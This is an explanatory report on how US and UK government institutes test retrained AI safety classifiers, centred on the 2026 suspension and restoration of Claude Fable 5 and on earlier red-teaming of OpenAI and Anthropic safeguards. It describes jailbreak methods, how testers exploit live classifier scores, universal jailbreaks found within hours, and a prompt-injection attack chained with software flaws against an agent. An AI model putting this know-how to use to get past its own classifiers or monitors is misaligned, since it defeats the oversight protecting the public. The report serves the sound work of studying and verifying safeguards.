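# Government testing of retrained AI safety classifiers: what independent verification of a developer's fix can and cannot establish

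## What are safety classifiers, and which government bodies test them?

A safety classifier is an automated system that runs alongside an AI model. It reads users' requests, the model's answers or the model's internal activity, and blocks what it scores as harmful. Developers of the most capable models rely on classifiers mainly to prevent misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. Knowledge in both fields is "dual use", meaning that it can be used for good or harm. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a program can use that knowledge to repair it or to break in.

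Classifiers make mistakes, and some users deliberately look for ways past them. When someone finds a way past a classifier, the developer can retrain it and ask an outside body to test it. The clearest case so far involves Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after retraining a classifier that a US government centre then tested. How much such a test can establish depends partly on where the classifier sits in a larger system and who does the testing.

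### One request, several layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question is routine from a virologist but alarming from a very few other people. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of OpenAI models, gives this sort of troubleshooting as an example of help that OpenAI restricts for ordinary users. It also describes how the system handles such a request.

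The first defence against dangerous requests is refusal training, which teaches the model by example to decline them. OpenAI trains this behaviour separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. Refusal training sometimes fails. On OpenAI's held-out biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the family, avoided an unsafe answer in 94.3% of the severe cases and 91.1% of the dual-use ones.

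Meanwhile, a fast classifier checks only whether the conversation is about biology or cybersecurity, so a pupil's question about cell division triggers it just as the virus experiment does. Sol also has classifiers that read activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing its answer. In higher-risk uses, these classifiers can pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs.

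A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, reviews anything the fast stage flags by comparing the exchange with a written taxonomy of threats. The system answers the pupil's question but blocks the virus troubleshooting because it falls in a restricted category.

Developers handle blocked requests differently. OpenAI lets users retry on a less capable model, while Anthropic switches models automatically. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By August, when the company published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), blocked biology requests went to Opus 5. Users probably prefer this fallback to a refusal, but outside testers may end up measuring the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could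 not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. On one benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Any test result therefore applies to a specific configuration, meaning the exact combination of model, classifiers, thresholds and settings tested.

A final layer works after the conversation has ended. If monitoring repeatedly flags an account, OpenAI can send it for deeper automated and sometimes human review, then restrict, suspend or ban it. An attacker who gets past the classifier once may still lose the account. Vetted researchers can apply for a more permissive configuration.

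Putting a fast stage before a slow one saves computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type that Anthropic ran in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. Its first stage is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the model's activations into a probability of harm with almost no extra computation. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million queries, that is roughly 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal. The probe can escalate readily because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but goes unnoticed by the user. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's.

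### How a classifier learns, and what the threshold does

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and machines now write most of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's classifiers, which starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is not. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category. Further automated steps translate and paraphrase these, and generate attack attempts to train the classifier. The researchers also add a large pool of harmless material from contractors. Without enough harmless examples, a classifier can easily treat every mention of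 chemistry as a threat.

Each example has a label, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores are close to the labels. The label applies to a whole answer, but the classifier has to produce a score at every token (a word or piece of a word) so that the system can stop an answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier to predict, from each partial answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful.

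Cybersecurity needs more than two categories, and Anthropic's follow-up post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards sets out four. Anthropic's classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), at least until the company can better establish who is asking. They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth category is low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.

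A classifier outputs a score *s*, and the system blocks whenever *s* is at or above a threshold *t* that the developer picks. Lowering *t* stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as homework questions. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Researchers often set the threshold by first deciding how much refusal they will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then looked at how many attacks got through.

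### Four terms, and a museum quiz

Suppose a museum's chatbot must not reveal the answers to a 40-question children's quiz. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as a wording that makes the chatbot reveal the answer to question 7. If the same wording also works on the other 39 questions without any redesign, it is a universal jailbreak. The museum's staff then make 200 jailbreak attempts, and the safeguards stop 190 of them, a block rate of 95% on those attempts. If the chatbot refuses to tell a visitor when the café opens, that refusal is a false positive.

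A jailbreak can be called "universal" without working on every request. OpenAI uses the term for jailbreaks that succeed across many different prohibited requests, and Sharma and colleagues use it for those that work on the vast majority of queries in a domain. In practice, each test needs a numerical threshold. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early system, offered up to $15,000, and asked for answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although some participants extracted some harmful information. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five. So when a developer reports that no one found a universal jailbreak, it means that no one met a particular threshold, usually one the developer set.

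Block rates also depend heavily on the test set. OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in an evaluation it built to be difficult, so neither figure is an estimate of how much real misuse the system stops.

Developers often estimate false positives from the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, assuming that nearly all of that traffic is harmless. By this measure, the improved classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

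### What retraining changes

After a jailbreak, the developer can add examples of the new attack to the training data, rewrite the rules that generate the data, or move the threshold. Moving the threshold is quick but blunt, because it changes the cut-off without changing the scores. Retraining on new examples or on data generated from new rules changes the scores, so the classifier may learn to separate two kinds of request that it used to confuse.

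*Redeploying Fable 5* says only that Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour in the jailbreak report. Anthropic gave more detail about its August biology update, which loosened the restrictions. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, took comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. The announcement gives no matching figure for harmful requests, so readers must rely on Anthropic's account of what the classifier still catches.

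Repeated retraining does not necessarily degrade a classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) followed a small commercial guardrail model through six rounds of updates, each responding to a new kind of harmful content or a known jailbreak method. On one category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the model's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98 within two versions, passing the 95 required for deployment. Its scores on general safety benchmarks held steady, which the paper attributes to retraining on all the retained data each time. A rival system designed to adapt on its own scored 18.80 on the same category. Its detector for unfamiliar inputs classified the new content as ordinary traffic, so the system never started learning. Retraining therefore depends on a person or an automated system detecting the gap first.

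Retraining a classifier usually leaves the underlying model unchanged. For example, Fable 5 shares its model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners. Retraining a classifier around Fable 5 changes which requests reach the shared model, but not what that model can do. The software that connects the classifier to the model also stays the same, and it can fail independently. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be an engineering error that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

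### The American and British institutes

Two government bodies do most of the testing that matters here. Both work through voluntary arrangements with developers.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce (NIST, 2024). In June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). The science-policy organisation SSTI reported that its tasks included voluntary agreements with AI developers.

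By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, mentions a recent executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 description of the centre's job, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre was still called CAISI when it tested Fable 5, and most documents about that test use the older name.

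The centre is small and currently unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. It still issues guidance, and in October it released ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. That same month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

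The British body is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. The UK government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in February 2025. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and says that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

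This kind of access goes well beyond what customers get. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let UK AISI read the safety reasoner's working, see the exact policy wording and watch the classifier's labels in real time. Testers call this grey-box access because they can see some of the internals but not all. In the US, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It also promised that, after significant jailbreaks, it would share new safeguards with government partners for independent testing.

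Verification, approval and certification are easy to confuse. Verification is an outside party's test of a specific claim, as when an engineer checks that a lift's brakes hold the load its maker states. Approval is permission to run the lift, given by someone with the power to grant it. Certification is an authorised body's formal statement that the lift meets a published standard.

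## What did the US government's test of the Claude Fable 5 fix show?

CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic says its researchers thought highly of both. Almost nothing else about the test is public. CAISI does not appear to have disclosed how many attacks it tried, how it tried them or what share got through. The events around the test are much better documented, and they help explain why several news reports credited the test with more than anyone had claimed.

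### The tests before launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards before the release. Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system, and challenged testers to get the model to complete them. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

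Several of the testers attacked the older Opus 4.8, behind a very similar set of safeguards, rather than Fable 5, so their results are indirect evidence about Fable 5. The public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for any flaws they find, used the same classifier but a probe trained on Opus 4.8's activations. The table combines figures from the system card with those in SC Media's news report on the launch, *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

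| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks specific to simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards | Five days | One exploit of a Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
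| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to parts of longer tasks |

Anthropic also ran its own automated attacks, with up to 400 turns per task. These succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The company cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber operations.

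UK AISI probably made the most worrying progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task in which it operated software tools by itself, but they could not reliably get it through a complete long task. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the hours spent to measure the safeguards' strength. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

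Anthropic dropped qualifications from its summary of this evidence within three days. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that UK AISI had "made progress towards one". On 12 June, the company wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, leaving out the limit to long tasks and UK AISI's progress. The shorter claim may still be true, depending on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. But people who read only that claim would not learn that a government team had got past the safeguards on single questions within hours.

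The US government also took part in the pre-launch testing. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had together spent "thousands of hours" attacking the safeguards. It did not break down that total, so the US share is unknown. The system card has a section for UK AISI's findings, in the institute's own words, but none under CAISI's name.

### Three days on the market

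Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), originally from the financial news site TheStreet, reports that Amazon took its findings to the Commerce Department on 12 June, not to Anthropic, and that Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor.

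At 5:21pm Eastern time that day, Anthropic received an export control directive. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's response to problems with the release had led to the export controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic and some security experts, including Katie Moussouris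 in CyberScoop, disputed that the behaviour was a serious breach.

At this stage, Anthropic and the government did not have an agreed description of the fault. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Testing a fix for a known attack requires first establishing which attack it is, so Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent part of the following two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence together.

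Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, led the negotiations in Washington. Meanwhile, the company worked closely with the government to train the new classifier, and accepted that the classifier would interrupt harmless coding work more often. On 26 June, officials allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

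### "Over 99% of cases"

In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that with the new classifier, the specific technique in the Amazon report "is blocked in over 99% of cases". It added that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to one technique from one report. In the announcement, Anthropic does not say who measured it or attribute it to CAISI. Anthropic's own staff are the most likely candidates, because the figure comes directly after the account of how they trained the classifier. Amazon's researchers knew the technique best and were well placed to check the figure, but Anthropic mentions them only as partners in reviewing the original evidence.

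"Cases" is also undefined. A case could be one prompt, a whole conversation or one attempt at a task. A thousand cases could be the same prompt repeated or many variations on the technique, which would be a much harder test. Anthropic gives no number of trials and does not explain how it produced them.

The system card, published three weeks earlier, reports a nearly identical figure in much more detail. ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to write exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes (99.3%). The total matches the test's design of 41 flaws, five attempts at each, and two ways of running the model (41 × 5 × 2 = 410). On average, the flag came after 27 turns, so the model had usually done some work by then.

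ExploitBench does not measure resistance to jailbreaks, so its 99.3% figure is not evidence about the Amazon technique. But it gives a denominator, defines an episode and reports the point at which the safeguards reacted. Readers have none of this information for the retrained classifier, so they cannot tell, for instance, whether a "blocked" case means that Fable 5 produced nothing useful or that it produced something useful before the block.

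### "Extraordinarily strong"

Anthropic says CAISI researchers have tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

This account of what government testers think comes from Anthropic. Neither CAISI nor its parent agency, NIST, appears to have published its own statement about the test to compare it with. The method, the number of trials, the hours spent and the number of testers also seem to be unpublished. One possible reason is that officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

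The finding refers to the *prior* safeguards, which Amazon's technique had already beaten. If CAISI's researchers still considered those safeguards extraordinarily strong, "extraordinarily strong" cannot mean "stops the Amazon technique". It presumably describes something broader, such as how much skill and time an attacker needs to find any serious jailbreak.

Safeguards can be very hard to defeat in general and still have a narrow gap. Anthropic describes the Amazon finding in this way, as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin, and CAISI's researchers may have looked at the same evidence and agreed. But a verdict that applies equally to the old and new safeguards gives no information about what the fix changed.

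Running the same attacks against both versions and reporting how many got through each would supply that information. CAISI had access to both versions, so it may have done this. Or it may have tested the old safeguards before launch with one set of attacks and the new ones in late June with another. Anthropic's sentence fits either possibility. In the second case, it would be much harder to attribute any improvement to the retrained classifier.

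It is also unclear whether CAISI's researchers looked for new ways past the retrained classifier or only replayed the reported one, and whether they spent an afternoon or most of the two weeks on it. "Extraordinarily strong" would be a more impressive verdict after a long search for new ways past the classifier than after a short replay.

CAISI could have published more without revealing the attack. In four short paragraphs of the June system card, UK AISI described what its testers achieved, roughly how long they took, where they failed and which conclusions the results would not support, without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat the attack. A similar note from CAISI would have answered most of the questions above.

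### "Analyze and approve"

The third claim comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic over two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His stated aims were to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government" and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

Lutnick's department had imposed the export controls and houses CAISI, so the word "approve" has more weight from him than from a newspaper. But he describes the model as approved, and in that sentence he doesn't mention the classifier, a test by CAISI or a block rate.

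The approval also seems to have rested on things other than test results. CyberScoop described the return of the models as an agreement between Anthropic and the department. In a letter quoted by the BBC and repeated in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the company reportedly also agreed to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity.

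The government's treatment of Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. That model runs with its cyber safeguards lifted, so a better classifier on Fable 5 does little to make Mythos 5 safer. Yet the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it cleared Fable 5, then ended the controls on both models on the same day. For Mythos 5, at least, officials must have relied on something else, most likely Anthropic's control over who could use it. How much CAISI's test contributed to the decision on Fable 5 is unknown.

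### How the claims grew

Within days, some news reports had merged the three claims. The Miami Herald reported on 3 July that CAISI had "independently tested and approved" the new safeguards before the controls were lifted, and later in the article referred to "CAISI sign-off". Anthropic had written that CAISI tested the safeguards, and Lutnick had written that the government approved the model, but neither had written that CAISI approved anything. The merged account also omitted the old safeguards, which were the best clue that CAISI's praise was not specifically about the fix.

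The changes in other reports were smaller. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, correctly attributed the account of CAISI's finding to Anthropic, but applied the finding only to the new safeguards, under a heading that called them "US-Approved". He also wrote that the researchers had "described" the safeguards as extraordinarily strong, whereas Anthropic had written that they "agree", which leaves open whether CAISI or Anthropic chose that description.

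Some coverage also overstated what the 99% figure covered. The subheading of Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* credited the safeguards with blocking "nearly all known exploits", but the article itself limited the figure to the technique that Amazon had flagged, attributed it to Anthropic, and mentioned that CAISI had evaluated both sets of protections. The newsletter *AISN #76* similarly described a system that "detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy", implying that the figure applied to jailbreaks in general.

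In *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*, Lacsina changed "cases" to "tests", which makes the number sound like the result of a formal trial. The article's opening also said the new protections had "satisfied US regulators". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* repeated the 99% sentence almost word for word but without attribution, presenting a company's claim about its product as fact.

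*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) gives a misleading account of a different test. Its summary line says Commerce withdrew the controls "after testing confirmed weaker models could do the same thing". Such testing did take place, but the results Anthropic published were its own. The summary line omits this, so a reader would naturally assume that the government had run the comparison, and perhaps that it had conceded the company's main argument.

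These slips are understandable. Anthropic put the 99% figure and CAISI's praise in a single paragraph, Lutnick used the word "approve" at about the same time, and journalists had no CAISI document in which to check its findings. Cybersecurity Dive still worded its report carefully. It quoted Anthropic's sentence about CAISI, including the reference to both sets of safeguards, and attributed it to Anthropic.

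### Jailbreak claims and later versions

In its announcement, Anthropic predicted many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones even with the retrained classifier. It said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The company also opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, to review new findings.

Whether a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 is evidence about the fix depends partly on its date. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered an AI hacker who claimed a jailbreak shortly after the June launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Whoever was right, the attack came before the retrained classifier existed, so it is not evidence for or against the fix. For claims from after 1 July, it also matters which model answered, because an alarming answer from the fallback model, Opus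 4.8, could mean that the new classifier had worked.

Any conclusion CAISI's researchers reached in June applies to an earlier configuration of the safeguards. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August and released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in September. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards aim to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's but allow some vulnerability discovery. The affair began when Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so Fable 5.1 may now permit some of what the June classifier was meant to block.

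## How does an institute retest a safeguard after a fix?

An institute can retest a fix by replaying the reported attack against the repaired system, then looking for new attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have described other rounds of government testing in more detail than the Fable 5 test. In one case, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, even as OpenAI kept improving its safeguards. In another, UK AISI could not check the final fix because the version it received had a configuration problem.

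### From access to write-up

Testing begins with an access agreement, which a developer can refuse. According to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release. Neither side disclosed whether the institute would get access later. Testing after release can still find weaknesses, but attackers may find them first.

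The testers then need a set of requests that the safeguards should block, and developers supply many of these. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the malicious queries for UK AISI's cyber test. If the developer's set leaves out some kind of harm, a perfect score is no evidence that the safeguards block requests involving that harm. In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, some testers used scoring guides written by experts. These probably helped, but they still followed OpenAI's own classification of biological risks.

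Testers often develop an attack on an unprotected model first. Anthropic gave the institutes a range of systems, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them running, so testers could get an attack working and then adapt it as they added each safeguard back. They worked partly by hand and partly with automated systems that strengthen weak jailbreaks. One of these systems produced an effective universal jailbreak.

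Testers also need to know how capable the model remains under a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model unable to write working code, which makes them much less useful to an attacker. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether each jailbreak produced prohibited answers on several examples. It then tried the successful ones on longer tests, including the cybersecurity benchmarks ExploitBench and CyberGym, because it was most concerned about jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task.

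Next, the testers report what they found. OpenAI asks its outside testers for records of whole attacks so that its staff can reproduce them. If the staff never got an attack to work on the old system, they could learn little from its failure on the new one, because the attack may have been unreliable all along or they may have been running it wrongly.

The developer then makes the fix, and the testers replay the old attack. They can also vary it slightly to see whether the fix covers more than the exact wording in the report. The adaptive test takes longer. The testers use what they know about the fix to look for new ways past it. If they find one, they report it and the process repeats.

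The institutes' write-ups of these tests tend to be short. In September 2025, UK AISI and NIST each published a brief statement about their work with the two companies and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Most of what the public knows about that year's tests therefore comes from the developers whose systems the institutes tested.

### Why testers get more than an attacker

Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. A tester tries two wordings of the same request, which score 0.94 and 0.55. An ordinary user would see two identical refusals, but a tester with access to the scores would see that the second wording nearly worked and concentrate on it. The main advantage of grey-box access is that the tester learns something from every failed attempt.

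The table lists the main things government testers received in 2025, according to Anthropic's post and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

| What testers received | From | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions with some or all guardrails removed | Both | Testers can compare a full harmful answer with whatever leaks past the safeguards |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Both | The developer can repair weaknesses before launch |
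| Internal rules on prohibited content | Both | Testers can aim at the borderline between allowed and blocked |
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | Testers can see how close a blocked attempt came |
| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | OpenAI | Testers can see why a monitor let something through |
| Selected safeguards switched off | OpenAI | Testers can find out which layer is failing |
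| Account bans switched off | OpenAI | Testers can continue after the system has flagged them many times |

An institute's team usually has days or weeks to test a safeguard, while attackers have as long as the model stays available, and there are many more of them. Giving the team extra access makes up for some of that difference, so it is reasonable to judge the safeguard by what the team can do with that access. The access also helps the developer, who can repair a weakness more easily after learning which layer failed and why.

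The time testers take is a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for outsiders to find without its access and expertise. But an attacker needs only one success and can share it with others. If a grey-box team finds a weakness in six hours, readers can reasonably conclude that the weakness exists and that experts can find it quickly with help.

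### A software flaw and a weak classifier

Some fixes are much easier to check than others. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

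CAISI's team initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day after CAISI reported it.

Repeating this attack would be a quick way to test the fix. If the fix had done nothing, each attempt would still succeed about half the time, and the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Ten straight failures would therefore be strong evidence that OpenAI had blocked that particular attack. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI ran it again.

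Finding and fixing classifier weaknesses took months of repeated work. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers based on their earlier findings.

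UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software or correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by giving the classifiers focused training. It also ran a known-attack test, in which it collected universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against OpenAI's monitoring systems and used them to measure improvements.

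Several of the problems were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier would probably not have helped, because a classifier cannot block material that never reaches it. UK AISI found these gaps by testing the product end to end, and could easily have missed them if it had tested only the classifier.

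According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags while doing so. A real attacker who did the same would probably lose the account before finishing.

That last step is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. It also assumes that the attacker's activity stays visible in one place. But OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the cyber threat as including users who spread a harmful project over several accounts.

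Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release, and were in daily contact with the company at critical times. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. But it decided that a patch for one universal jailbreak would be too narrow, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

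A larger repair of this sort needs a more extensive retest. If testers only replay the old jailbreak, they check a small part of the new architecture, and the new parts may have weaknesses of their own. Some of what testers learned about the old design also no longer applies. So a developer that makes the more thorough repair may, for a while, have less outside evidence about its safeguards than one that makes a small patch.

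### The fix that UK AISI could not check

UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 around the time of its release in April 2026. After six hours of expert work, its testers had a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges in which the model used tools.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI would normally have replayed the jailbreak against the final version and looked for others. But the version it received had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final configuration worked.

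The jailbreak may well have stopped working. OpenAI reported that its final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from outside testing campaigns. But OpenAI describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test, so the claim may not cover the six-hour jailbreak. It also concerns attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

News reports described the configuration problem differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributed the statement about the problem to UK AISI and reported only that the institute could not verify the final version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* placed the problem in the "deployed version", which would mean the public was using a misconfigured product. OpenAI's card places it in "the version provided", which most naturally means the copy UK AISI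 was testing. On that reading, the problem spoiled the test but is not evidence that the public product was faulty.

In the museum example, staff retrain the chatbot's filter after a visitor gets the quiz answers out of it, and they invite an inspector to check the fix. The inspector tests a copy in the back office, which may not have the same filter as the chatbot in the lobby. Even a careful inspector could then approve a new filter that is only on the copy, or report a failure that staff have already repaired in the lobby.

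This kind of mismatch can arise in many more ways in real systems. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns differ. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra have these classifiers, but Luna, the smallest model in the family, does not, so a test of Sol's safeguards cannot simply replace a test of Luna's.

Two customers using the same model may also face different safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. A tester whose account has triggered hundreds of flags could face stricter safeguards than a new user, unless the developer prevents it.

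Configuration mistakes are also easy to make without noticing. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected scores it had published almost three weeks earlier for Astra on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. OpenAI had been running an ordinary benchmark on its own model.

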